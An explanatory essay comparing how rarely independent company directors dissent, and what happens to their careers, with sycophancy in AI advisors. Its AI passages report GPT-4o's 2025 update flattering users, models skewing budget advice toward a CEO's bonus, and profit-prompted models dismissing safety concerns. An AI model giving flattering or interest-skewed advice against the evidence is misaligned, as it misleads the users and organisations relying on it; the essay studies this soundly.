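# Designing AI advisors that dissent when their principals are wrong

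## What do company directors have to do with AI advisors?

Company directors and AI chatbots both assess proposals for people who rely on their advice. They often have information those people lack, and they can endorse a proposal or object to it. Both also have incentives to endorse it regardless of its merits. Economists have studied this problem in directors for decades. Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to publish how their independent directors vote, so researchers can see who objects and track what happens to them afterwards. Research on AI systems that endorse proposals regardless of merit is only a few years old.

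Suppose the largest shareholder of a listed company owns 34% of it, the average largest stake among the companies studied in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016). The same shareholder owns all of a private company that wants to borrow 100 million yuan. The bank will lend only if the listed company guarantees the loan, which means promising to repay it if the private company cannot. If the private company defaults on the whole loan, the listed company's other shareholders bear 66 million yuan of the loss and get nothing in return. A director of the listed company has to vote yes or no when the chairman puts the guarantee to the board.

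This director is invented, but the practice is real. *Governance Structure and Related Party Loan Guarantees* (Chen, Arnoldi and Na, 2015) examines 1,785 listed Chinese firms in family-controlled groups and describes such guarantees as a way for the family to take value from minority shareholders. Directors sometimes refuse to support deals of this general kind. In June 2004, three independent directors of Ha Ci dissented over related-party transactions initiated by the company's controlling shareholders. Jiang and colleagues report that China's securities regulator immediately opened an investigation, named the dissent as the trigger, and penalised the company and its chairman.

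A user might ask an AI chatbot whether their business plan is any good when its forecast depends on more customers than the shop could serve. A chatbot that praises the plan fails this user much as a director who approves the guarantee without question fails the minority shareholders. A similar case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users reported that it praised a business idea for selling literal excrement on a stick, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it "aimed to please the user".

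### The director's two loyalties

Shareholders own a company but mostly do not run it. They elect a board. According to *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025), the board's main jobs under the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance include setting strategy, monitoring the managers, choosing the senior ones and deciding how the company handles risk. Boards do much of this by voting on proposals. A 2004 survey of 204 Chinese companies, which Jiang and colleagues cite, found an average of 7.4 board meetings a year with 3.6 proposals at each, or about 27 proposals a year. Company chairmen put 88% of the proposals on the agenda, and managers or large shareholders sponsored the rest, so a director is nearly always voting on something that an insider wants.

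An independent director is a board member with no management post and no material business tie to the company, whose job is to monitor its managers. In China, someone who represents an outside shareholder with more than 1% of the shares does not count as independent, while the usual threshold in the United States is 10%. At least a third of the directors of a Chinese listed company must be independent. The median board in the study by Jiang and colleagues has nine members, three of them independent, so the independent directors cannot block a proposal by themselves.

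Independence in this sense concerns money and employment, not how the director got the seat. Large shareholders or managers often nominate the independent directors. A shareholder meeting then elects them for three years, and the company may reappoint them for one more term. Their legal duty is to the shareholders, but they owe their nomination, and possibly their next one, to the people they are supposed to watch. Jiang and colleagues call these incentives "two-sided". Directors want to stay on good terms with the present insiders, but other companies, and observers such as the press and regulators, may value a reputation for independence. They also cite an older argument that boards keep existing directors largely for loyalty and recruit new ones largely for reputation. If that is right, a single act of dissent can hurt a director at one company and help at the next. Economists call the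 effect of such prospects on current behaviour "career concerns". In the Chinese data, dissent means a vote of "against" or "abstain", and it occurs at only about 0.6% of board meetings.

### Whom an AI advisor serves

A principal is the person or body that an advisor serves and whose decision the advice should improve. In the economic theory of delegation, problems arise when the agent knows things the principal cannot easily check and wants something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies that theory to AI systems and adopts its term "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal intended and what the principal gets.

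A director's principal is the shareholders as a body, but the managers or the controlling owner make proposals in the shareholders' name. Calling that principal "wrong" is shorthand for saying that such a proposal would harm the shareholders. The chatbot's user, by contrast, both wrote the plan and will bear the loss. But the chatbot's principals also include the business that deploys it in its own product and the developer that trained it, so its position is not necessarily simpler than the director's.

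A bank might put a chatbot in its app, and a customer might ask it whether to take out a loan. The bank earns money if the answer is yes, and the company that made the model wants to keep the bank as a customer and avoid a scandal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for settling conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, "developers" (businesses that build on its models) and users. OpenAI also states there that it aims to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. In the Model Spec itself, OpenAI lists maintaining its "license to operate" among its goals and concedes that these goals sometimes conflict. Both documents state OpenAI's intentions and are not evidence of how its models behave.

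Some of the connection comes from experiments that put AI systems inside a company. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) found that telling a model to pursue profit biased it toward dismissing borderline safety concerns, including some that a board should hear about. The setting was simple, with one document per trial.

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) gave an AI advisor a divided loyalty much like a director's. They asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign. A memo showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. The company was on course to miss that target by $30,000 in half the trials and to exceed it by $40,000 in the other half. Cutting the spending would raise this year's income but reduce income in later years. So and Imas instructed every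 model to be objective and told it, in two sentences, whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cuts larger by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, though nobody had asked any of the models to favour the boss. The increase was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 points for those reporting to the auditor. An equipment purchase that had no effect on operating income produced no such shift. The 3.8-point gap between chief executive and auditor is weak evidence on its own, since chance would produce one at least that large about one time in fifteen. A follow-up with four models is more convincing. The models always reported to the chief executive, and So and Imas changed only who would get the bonus. The shift was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive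 and 4.2 when it went to another executive. Most of the models were small or already old by late 2026, and three of the eight showed no significant shift toward the chief executive's interest in the main experiment.

### Sycophancy and honest disagreement

Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the principal believes or wants to hear, against the evidence. Not all researchers use the word this way. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found five methods of measuring it and no common definition. They also object that the word implies a motive, currying favour, which the tests do not measure. The definition used here concerns only the answer and the evidence, so it applies whether or not a system has motives.

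*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the answer moves toward that cue; and the move makes the answer a worse guide to the truth, for instance by leaving out a needed correction. Agreement or kindness alone is therefore not enough. In the shop example, the cue is the user's evident pride in the plan. A chatbot that warms its tone is not sycophantic if it still points out the impossible customer numbers. It is sycophantic if it praises the forecast and doesn't mention the numbers, even if every sentence it writes is true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) puts this kind of sycophancy in its own category: praise of a user's plans, decisions or work "without sufficient critique".

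Honest disagreement is dissent that follows from the advisor's own reading of the evidence, given when the principal is wrong and withheld when the principal is right. An advisor can fall short of this by agreeing when the principal is wrong (a missed objection) or by disagreeing when the principal is right (a false objection).

Failing to object is not always sycophancy. The director may not have read the papers, and the chatbot may not be able to do the sum. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) kept only questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so ignorance could not explain why it then echoed a user's wrong answer. They also compared the model's internal activity when it agreed with true claims and with false ones. The two patterns were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same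 direction, 0 means unrelated), but the similarity fell to about 0.07 by the 25th layer. Strengthening the pattern for sycophantic agreement made the model echo more false claims and left its agreement with true ones largely unchanged. The questions were about basic arithmetic and plain facts, which are much simpler than business plans, but the result suggests that reducing sycophancy need not reduce agreement in general.

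### Why a count of objections is not enough

How often advisors object is not enough alone to judge them by. Suppose a principal makes 100 decisions, of which 20 are wrong and 80 are sound. A careful advisor objects to 18 of the wrong ones and 8 of the sound ones. A contrarian objects to half of the wrong ones and half of the sound ones. A yes-man never objects.

| Advisor | Objections | Missed objections | False objections |
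|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 26 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Contrarian | 50 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Yes-man | 0 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |

The contrarian objects nearly twice as often as the careful advisor but is useless, because only 10 of its 50 objections concern wrong decisions. That is 20%, the same share the principal would have expected without asking anyone. The chance that a decision is wrong rises from 20% to 69% (18 of 26) when the careful advisor objects and falls to under 3% (2 of 74) when the careful advisor stays silent.

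If the principal always follows the advice, replacing the yes-man with the contrarian prevents 10 bad decisions but also blocks 40 good ones. The contrarian is therefore better only if a bad decision does more than four times as much harm as missing a good one. A loan guarantee that could ruin the company might meet that condition, but most marketing campaigns would not.

Real data rarely fill in the whole table. Chinese voting records show who objected to what, but nobody marks the proposals as right or wrong afterwards, so directors' false objections are hard to count. People who test AI systems can write questions with known answers and count both errors, if they design the test to do so. A test that counts how often a model changes its answer under pressure, for example, would penalise a model that changed its mind for a good reason. *FIGS* (2026), a test that uses longer conversations,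 tags a switch to the user's position only when the user has offered no new reasons.

A sycophantic advisor does not necessarily leave people worse off than no advisor. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a measurably sycophantic model still improved people's accuracy, on average, on tasks that had a correct answer. A knowledgeable yes-man may therefore be worth consulting, though a franker advisor with the same knowledge would help more.

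### How far the two cases match

| Part of the case | Director | AI advisor | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Managers or large shareholders often choose the candidate | A developer trains the model; a business or user picks it | Partial: a developer also shapes the advisor's judgement |
| Reappointment | Insiders influence whether the director gets a second term | Users return or leave; the developer keeps or withdraws a version | Close in effect, loose in motive |
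| Reputation | Other companies may offer seats | Other customers may choose the model | Loose: the gain goes to the developer |
| Disclosure | China publishes dissenting votes and reasons | Conversations are mostly private; some test results are public | Loose |
| Liability | A director may face penalties in person | Any liability falls on a company | Very loose |

The comparison between directors and AI advisors is most useful for understanding reappointment. Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update, some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update. Approval from the people receiving the advice decided whether the advisor kept its post, much as it can for a director. A director can soften their advice with the next term in mind, whereas training that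 rewards answers people like can push a model toward agreement even if it foresees nothing and has no wish to keep its post.

The comparison on disclosure is also loose on the directors' side, because the United States and other major markets do not publish individual directors' votes. The comparison on liability hardly holds. Jiang and colleagues explain that a Chinese director who voted against a proposal that later harmed public shareholders can escape the penalties imposed on directors who approved it. Dissent is therefore partly a way for directors to protect themselves. The rules have since changed further. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) discusses reforms affecting independent directors through the scandals at Kangmei Pharmaceutical, Xintai Electric and Zhangzidao. The threat of a fine or ban gives a director a reason to speak up, but a chatbot has no money or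 licence to lose, so a penalty can change its advice only by changing what its developer or the business deploying it does.

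## How often do independent directors dissent, and which ones do it?

Independent directors almost never vote against a proposal. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Regulatory Penalties*, searched the annual reports and meeting announcements of 3,728 Chinese listed companies for dissent between 2004 and 2019. Independent directors cast about 2.83 million votes in those years, of which 3,494 were dissents, or roughly one in 810.

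The dissent rate depends heavily on whether it is measured by proposal, meeting or company. Ding and colleagues found that at least one independent director dissented on 0.27% of proposals, at 0.51% of meetings and at 2.65% of companies in a given year. Over their whole study period, 14.5% of companies had at least one dissent. Jiang and colleagues found 859 disputed proposals from 2004 to 2012, and their rates were similar, at about 0.6% of meetings and 3.0% of companies a year. Over those nine years, 5.9% of independent directors dissented at least once. Jiang and colleagues' meeting figure is rougher because they estimated the total number of meetings from a survey, whereas Ding and colleagues counted them. Ding and colleagues had to assume that every director voted yes unless the records showed otherwise, because companies rarely name the directors who vote in favour.

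Most independent directors who dissent do so alone and only once. Of the 859 disputed proposals that Jiang and colleagues found, 597 had only one dissenter, and about 62% of the dissenters did not dissent again during the study period. Investments, mergers and restructurings made up 30% of the disputed proposals, and transactions with related parties another 16%. Boards passed 92% of the disputed proposals.

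### What happens before the vote

Outsiders rarely see the discussion that precedes a board vote. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) obtained the full minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake, covering one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. The minutes run to 4,758 pages and record what each person said at 402 meetings.

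The votes appear to show almost as little dissent as the Chinese ones. Boards rejected the chief executive's proposal, wholly or in part, in 2.5% of decisions, and the vote was not unanimous in 3.3%. (The working paper's abstract gives 3.3% for disagreement with the chief executive, but the published article (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach 2013) gives 2.5%.) In 99% of cases the board had only one option to accept or reject.

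Directors often disagreed during the discussion, but in many cases those in the minority then voted with the majority. Boards asked for more information on 8% of the issues and took some initiative of their own on another 8.1%. One board, for instance, spent two meetings discussing which employees should get a company car and then wrote a new policy. In 63% of meetings, the board asked for more information, took an initiative, or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once.

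At two of the companies, the board thought that the chief executive's proposed budget needed large cuts. One board demanded a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the original budget. In a count of votes, the second board would appear to support the chief executive, even though its directors also thought the budget needed large cuts.

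The Israeli rates are several times the Chinese ones, but this does not show that Israeli directors are braver. The Israeli minutes were private and cover all directors, not only independent ones. The government appointed these directors and in practice did not base their reappointment on performance. Any of these differences could raise the rate, and eleven companies are too few to separate their effects.

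More recent figures come from South Korea. In June 2026 the newspaper The Asia Business Daily reviewed board votes at 100 listed companies in the country's largest business groups. Boards rejected or deferred only eight of 2,929 agenda items. Few of those eight were victories for the outside directors, because the inside directors or the controlling shareholder usually already agreed with them. Seven more items passed despite an objection. One was LG Electronics' purchase of control of a robotics company, which a single outside director opposed, saying it would bring little benefit to the business. Boards amended nine other items after outside directors commented on them, then approved them.

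South Korea's Fair Trade Commission found similar results in a wider survey. Boards passed 9,581 of 9,618 items (99.6%) as proposed between May 2024 and May 2025, the highest share in five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Heads Retreat, Boards Rendered Powerless... Responsible Management Still Distant for Major Conglomerates* (2025).

| Boards | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
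| China, 2004–2019 | Votes by independent directors that were dissents | 0.12% |
| China, 2004–2019 | Proposals with at least one such dissent | 0.27% |
| China, 2004–2019 | Meetings with at least one such dissent | 0.51% |
| China, 2004–2012 | Independent directors who ever dissented | 5.9% |
| Israel, 2007–2009 | Decisions that departed from the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% |
| Israel, 2007–2009 | Decisions without a unanimous vote | 3.3% |
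| South Korea, 2026 review | Items that boards rejected or deferred | 0.27% |
| South Korea, 2024–2025 | Items that boards did not pass as proposed | 0.38% |

The table lists 0.27% for both China and Korea, but the two figures are not comparable. The Chinese figure covers every proposal that drew a dissent, most of which passed, while the Korean figure covers items that failed or were postponed. If 92% of the disputed Chinese proposals passed throughout the period, Chinese boards blocked only about 0.02% of all proposals after an independent director objected.

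### Why a low rate is ambiguous

Suppose two companies' management teams each draw up 1,000 proposals, 50 of which would harm shareholders. Company A's board is known for objecting, so its managers drop 45 of the harmful proposals before the meeting, and the directors oppose the other five. Company B's managers expect no objections and put all 50 to the vote. Its directors oppose five and approve 45.

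| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals that managers drop | 45 | 0 |
| Proposals that reach the vote | 955 | 1,000 |
| Proposals that directors oppose | 5 | 5 |
| Dissent rate an outsider sees | 0.52% | 0.50% |
| Bad proposals that directors approve | 0 | 45 |

Both boards have a dissent rate of about 0.5%, but board A stops or objects to every bad proposal, while the other board misses 90% of them. If board A's managers became even more cautious and dropped all 50 bad proposals, its dissent rate would fall to zero, the same as that of a board that approves everything. A rise in dissent is just as hard to interpret, because directors may have become bolder or managers may have begun to propose worse things.

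Some evidence suggests that real boards resemble board A. An outside director at a large Korean group told The Asia Business Daily that companies often don't submit items that the board is likely to reject. Since 2001, Chinese rules have required companies to send directors the papers before a meeting, which gives managers a chance to ask for their views beforehand. Khanna and Ma (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, conjecture that dissent rates in other countries are at least as high as in China. They argue that Chinese boards work harder to settle disagreements before the vote because Chinese companies must publish any dissent. This is plausible, but testing it would take voting records from countries where companies can keep dissent secret.

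Other evidence shows that bad proposals reach the vote. Jiang and colleagues compared all listed companies and found more dissent at those with signs of trouble. If the amount related parties owed a company, relative to its assets, was one standard deviation above average, the chance of dissent in a year was 3.6%, against a base of 3.0%. Dissent was also more common at companies that guaranteed more of their related parties' loans and at less profitable companies. These differences would not appear if managers always withdrew proposals that directors would oppose.

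Jiang and colleagues also found less dissent where the largest shareholder held a bigger stake or was the state. They suggest that a powerful owner can influence board appointments and so end up with quieter directors. But a powerful owner might also settle disputes in private, which would reduce recorded dissent too. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know which proposals managers dropped or which approved proposals were bad, and voting records don't include either.

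### Comparing directors who vote on the same proposal

The same difficulty arises in studying which directors dissent. If tough directors tend to join well-run companies, or if managers stop making dubious proposals once a tough director arrives, tough directors would have little to oppose and would look meek in a comparison across companies.

Jiang and colleagues compared only directors who had voted on the same proposal. They kept the 721 proposals on which at least one independent director dissented and at least one approved. They left out 119 on which all the independent directors dissented and 19 for which they could not identify the dissenters exactly. This left 2,623 votes, of which 34.1% were dissents.

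Their model works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If p is the probability that a particular director dissents on a particular proposal, then in simplified form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × x

Here x is a characteristic of the director, such as age, and b is its effect. The term a is specific to the proposal and captures everything the directors voting on it have in common, including the company, its managers and how objectionable the proposal is. Because a is the same for two directors voting on the same proposal, subtracting one equation from the other removes it and leaves only the difference between the directors.

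A director's odds of dissenting are about 0.88 times those of an otherwise identical director ten years younger. If the younger director has the average 34.1% probability of dissenting, that director's odds are 0.341 / 0.659, or 0.517. Multiplying by 0.88 gives the older director odds of 0.455, or a probability of 31.3%, which is 2.8 percentage points lower.

That figure applies only to proposals that had already divided the independent directors. This design cannot establish whether the same ratio holds for all votes, but if it did, a director ten years older would dissent on about one vote in 920 instead of one in 810. The comparison excludes boards on which nobody objected, so it can help identify which director is most likely to dissent when someone does, but not why most boards never have a dissent.

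The table applies the same conversion to the other main characteristics. Each row starts from a director with a 34.1% chance of dissenting. In the rows for professions, that director belongs to a mixed group that includes consultants, engineers and retired people.

| How the other director differs | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | 0.88 | 31.3% |
| In a first term, not a second | 0.79 | 29.0% |
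| Has a social tie to the company's head | 0.70 | 26.6% |
| Attended a university whose entrance score was 100 points higher | 1.67 | 46.4% |
| Accountant | 2.29 | 54.2% |
| Lawyer | 1.85 | 48.9% |
| Former government official | 0.53 | 21.5% |
| Chief executive or chairman of another company | 0.34 | 15.0% |

### Directors who want another term

First-term directors were about five points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal. This result bears most directly on reappointment, because only first-term directors can still seek it from the insiders.

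Second-term directors also know the business better, which could explain the gap instead of career concerns. To test this, Jiang and colleagues added the director's years of board service in the same industry to the model. The gap between terms remained, and experience had no significant effect. This weakens the alternative explanation but doesn't rule it out, because years in an industry don't measure how well a director knows one company's managers.

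When Jiang and colleagues compared directors across different boards, the result reversed, with first-term directors dissenting slightly more often than second-term ones. They explain that managers are less likely to put forward a bad proposal when the directors are in their second term and readier to object. If they are right, directors in real companies deter bad proposals as board A does. The evidence is thin, since the reversed effect was barely distinguishable from zero and nobody observed the proposals that managers supposedly held back.

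### Reputation and age

Directors with more of a reputation to protect dissented more often. Jiang and colleagues measured reputation by how often the six largest newspapers had mentioned a director in the three years before the vote, excluding critical articles. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of this measure was associated with an increase of about four percentage points in the probability of dissent. Counting only earlier mentions matters because dissent itself attracts press coverage. The number of board seats a director held, a second measure of reputation, had a similar but somewhat smaller effect.

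Age mattered mainly among directors who already had a reputation. Among the 15% or so of directors with any favourable or neutral press mention, being ten years older multiplied the odds of dissent by 0.36, which lowers the probability from 45.6% to 23.1%. The effect was small and not significant among directors with no press mentions, and zero among those with a single board seat. This fits the theory of career concerns, in which a good reputation is worth most to someone who has one and has many working years left to use it. The average effect of 2.8 points combines a large effect in a small group with almost none in the rest, so it describes hardly any of the directors.

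### Profession, education and social ties

Jiang and colleagues say lawyers are by far the most likely to dissent, but in their main estimates comparing directors on the same proposal, accountants are more likely to. They explain the lawyers' behaviour by incentives: lawyers know the legal risks of approving a fraud, and a penalty would hurt their careers more. Accountants may simply be better placed to see what is wrong with a company's accounts, which are the subject of many disputes. Directors must notice a problem before an incentive to speak can affect them, but these data do not show how much of the difference between professions comes from expertise.

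Chief executives and chairmen of other companies were the least likely to object, presumably because they sympathise with managers. Executives of any rank from other companies make up 14% of the independent directors in the Chinese sample, compared with about half in the United States. If many of the American executives are chief executives or chairmen, and the same pattern holds there, this alone could make American boards dissent less than Chinese ones.

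A social tie means that the director and the chairman, chief executive or ultimate owner had served in the same military unit, attended the same university within three years of each other, come from the same city or province, or worked for the same employer. About one director in six had such a tie. A definition of independence that considers only money and employment would not disqualify a director for any of these ties, except perhaps a shared employer. Together, the ties reduced dissent more than being ten years older did.

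Directors from more selective universities, as measured by entrance scores, dissented more. Jiang and colleagues read the score as a sign of ability and status, both of which bring better outside opportunities. But abler directors, like accountants, could also dissent more because they spot more problems.

Other research only partly confirms this. Ma and Khanna (2013), in the working paper behind their summary, found that directors with foreign experience dissented more, but found no significant tendency for academics, accountants or lawyers to do so. According to Jiang and colleagues, that paper draws on written opinions that independent directors issue jointly, which may explain part of the difference. Zhang, Liu and Zhong (2024), in *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards*, also compared directors voting on the same proposal. They found more dissent among directors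 with foreign experience or a background in finance, and less among academics and people with higher degrees. Their data on education were missing for about 64% of the observations, so the result for degrees deserves little weight. The findings on profession are the least settled in these studies, so they are a weak basis for choosing advisors.

### Loyalty to the chair who appointed them

In China the board's chairman is usually more powerful than the chief executive, and opposing a proposal generally means opposing the chairman. Ma and Khanna found that 27% of dissent came in the last 60 days before either the chairman or the director left the board. These periods made up only 4% of the average director's tenure, so dissent was nearly nine times as frequent then as during the rest of it. Even in these periods, directors tended to give mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticised managers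 openly.

The published version, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), reports that directors were also more likely to dissent once the chairman who had appointed them was gone. Its proposed explanation is reciprocity, meaning that directors feel they owe support to the person who gave them the seat and feel less obliged once that person leaves. Zhang and colleagues report that in 55.5% of the 14,148 company-years Ma and Khanna examined, the sitting chairman had appointed every independent director on the board.

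The timing has other possible explanations. A company in trouble may lose its chairman and also produce more proposals worth opposing. A director who quarrels with the chairman may dissent and then leave because of the quarrel. The first explanation is less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues' comparison, because the directors in it all voted on the same proposal at the same company. In that comparison, directors whom a chairman had appointed had odds of dissent about 0.78 times those of their colleagues.

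This result still does not show that gratitude is the reason. A chairman may pick people who already share the chairman's views, and they would agree without feeling any debt. They would also be more likely to object after a successor with different views took over. If gratitude is the problem, having someone other than the principal appoint the advisor, or ruling out a further term, might solve it. If the problem is like-mindedness, a limit on terms would do little, and the choice of advisor would matter more.

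### Networks, status and penalties

Zhang and colleagues examined 1,785 disputed proposals at 454 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2013. Their count is higher than Jiang and colleagues' partly because it includes dissent by directors who are not independent. Directors who sit on several boards connect those boards, so the study measured each director's centrality, which reflects how many other directors they are linked to and how closely. Zhang and colleagues expected central directors to dissent more because they hear more about other companies and have a more visible reputation.

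The prediction held only for directors who were not independent. As centrality rose from near the bottom of its range to near the top, their predicted probability of dissent increased from 8.4% to 20.4%, while that of independent directors hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that independent directors, many of them academics or former officials, are less able to use what they hear, and that their future board seats depend on insiders who do not want trouble. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that well-known independent directors dissent more, unless press coverage and connections to other boards build different kinds of reputation.

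In the same study, after adjusting for other characteristics, independent directors had odds of dissent about 0.44 times those of directors who were neither independent nor on the company's payroll. The ratio for directors who drew a salary from the company was 0.43, so independent directors were about as reluctant to object as paid insiders. The directors who objected most were mostly people paid by a company that held shares in the firm. Some of them presumably represented large investors who did not control the firm, which would fit Jiang and colleagues' finding of more dissent where the second- to tenth-largest shareholders held concentrated stakes. A director with no stake in a company has less reason to oppose its managers, as well as less reason to favour them.

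Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Social hierarchy effect of political strategy*, examined Chinese listed companies from 2004 to 2016 and found that independent directors dissented less where the chairman also held a political position. They argue that the position raises the chairman's informal rank on the board, so other directors defer. In support of this, the effect was weaker where the independent directors themselves had high status, and stronger in regulated industries and in companies under strong Confucian influence. It was also weaker in state-owned companies. As with boards A and B, a comparison between boards leaves two possible explanations. Directors might defer to a politically connected chairman, or the company might make fewer proposals that they would oppose. The weaker effect among high-status directors favours deference but does not rule out the other explanation.

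Ding and colleagues used board networks to study how fear of punishment affects dissent. They identified 974 independent directors who had served on a board with someone the securities regulator later fined or banned, but who were not directly involved in the case. They compared these directors with unconnected colleagues on the same board in the same year or quarter. Before the penalty, the two groups voted alike. Afterwards, the connected directors were about twice as likely to dissent as their colleagues, and the difference lasted for several years. The difference was larger when the connected director shared the punished person's gender or professional background.

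A change in what managers proposed cannot easily explain the difference, because colleagues on the same board faced the same managers and largely the same proposals. The directors' formal duties had not changed either, but they had probably come to think they were more likely to be punished for staying silent. Even so, doubling a rate of one dissent in 810 votes gives only about one in 400.

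## What happens to the careers of directors who dissent?

Directors who dissent are less likely to keep their seat at the company whose proposal they opposed. It is less clear how other companies treat them. Two studies of directors in China cover many of the same years and reach opposite conclusions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the market for directors eventually rewards dissent with new seats. Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, find that directors who objected ended up losing more seats and gaining fewer than other directors, and conclude that the market does not reward dissent.

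The disagreement matters for the design of advisors. If outsiders reliably rewarded honest disagreement, it would matter less that the present principal punishes it.

### The seat at the same company

In Jiang and colleagues' sample, companies reappointed 44.6% of the dissenters and 55.6% of the other independent directors. Dissenters also left before the end of their term more often (10.7% against 7.1%).

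A company's troubles could cause both dissent and departures, so Jiang and colleagues compared directors on the same board in the same year. Dissenters' odds of leaving early were about 2.1 times those of the other directors. The estimate is imprecise and narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. It uses only 196 observations from 53 boards, because the comparison requires boards where some directors left and others stayed.

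The risk appeared mainly among little-known directors. Dissent multiplied the odds of early departure by 2.7 for directors whom the main newspapers had not mentioned and by 3.3 for those with only one board seat. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect among directors with press coverage or several seats. Reputation may protect dissenters, which would help explain why well-known directors dissent more, but the comparison included too few well-known directors to rule out an equally large risk for them.

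Jiang and colleagues checked whether some directors dissent because they are retiring from board work anyway. Dissenters who sat on several boards lost an average of 0.40 seats at other companies, while fellow independent directors on those boards lost 0.42. Dissenters were therefore not withdrawing from board work in general, though some may already have decided to leave the company whose proposal they opposed.

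### New seats at other companies

Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.148 more seats at other listed companies than colleagues on the same board who had not dissented, or about one extra seat for every seven dissenters. The average independent director earned 51,643 yuan a year from a seat, so this gain was worth roughly 7,600 yuan a year per dissenter. Only about a quarter of all the directors in this comparison gained any seats in the three years, so a director could not count on a reward.

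The gain was statistically significant only among little-known directors. It was 0.157 seats for those without press coverage and 0.059 for those with it. Jiang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that other companies learn more from a director's dissent when they don't yet have a firm opinion of that director. If the pattern is real, the directors who risk most by dissenting also have the most to gain. But the estimate for directors with press coverage is again very imprecise, and the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance.

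### Protection from personal penalties

Du and colleagues give an example of dissent protecting a director. Xinjiang Tunhe's two independent directors both resigned in June 2004. The securities regulator later punished the company's directors and top executives for a false statement in its 2003 annual report, but it spared one of the two independent directors, who had objected at board meetings in April 2004. An independent director at another company, Zhengzhou Baiwen, had earlier been fined 100,000 yuan for failing to oversee a fraudulent firm. The fine was about twice the average yearly pay for a board seat in Jiang and colleagues' data.

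Jiang and colleagues examined independent directors at companies that regulators had sanctioned for wrongdoing between 2004 and 2009. Of them, 43.9% received a personal penalty, ranging from public criticism to a ban from boards. After adjusting for other differences, dissenters' odds of a penalty were 0.56 times those of other directors, which lowers the probability to about 31%. This result, too, is significant only at the 10% level.

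The protection did not depend much on who had objected. When Jiang and colleagues compared directors on the same board, the difference between dissenters and others was no longer significant, because regulators mostly treated a board's independent directors alike. If anyone on the board had dissented, each independent director's odds of a penalty were about 42% lower. A director who stays silent while a colleague objects may therefore get most of the protection without annoying the insiders, which gives every director a reason to wait for someone else to speak.

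Avoiding a penalty probably helps a director's main career as well. Jiang and colleagues traced the full careers of 90 independent directors at sanctioned companies, 61 of whom had been penalised. Nearly 10% of the penalised directors were demoted or moved to a much smaller institution, compared with almost none of the others.

The fall from 43.9% to 31% applies only once regulators have sanctioned the company. Dissent almost always triggers an investigation, so it may also make such a sanction more likely. Jiang and colleagues do not estimate the combined effect on a director's risk. According to *Exodus* (Beneish, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a revised securities law increased penalties 17-fold from March 2020 for directors of companies that misreport. Neither study of careers covers this change.

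### Directors who objected in writing

Du and colleagues studied written opinions instead of votes. Chinese rules require independent directors to state their opinion publicly on certain decisions, such as appointments, executive pay and large loans to related companies. An opinion is "clean" if the director raises no objection and "modified" if the director expresses reservations, disagrees or declines to give a view. Between 2005 and 2010, only 138 of the 10,142 opinions in the main sample (1.36%) were modified. Loan guarantees were the most common subject.

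The study followed 294 directors who had issued modified opinions. Their average number of board seats fell from 1.59 in the year of the opinion to 1.31 a year later and 1.02 after two years. All 294 held at least one seat at the start, but 121 (41%) held none two years later.

Dissent cannot account for the whole decline, because many objectors would have lost seats anyway under the two-term limit. Du and colleagues found that over the following two years, objectors lost an average of 0.247 seats and directors who had given clean opinions lost 0.144, more than half as many. Objectors also gained fewer new seats, with an average of 0.095 against 0.158. Du and colleagues found no clear evidence that objectors moved to larger companies instead.

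When a director gave a modified opinion at one company, shares in the other companies on whose boards that director sat rose by an average of 0.31% in the three days around the opinion. They fell by 0.08% around a clean opinion. Du and colleagues infer that investors value a director who is willing to object, but that controlling shareholders, who often decide who sits on the board, do not.

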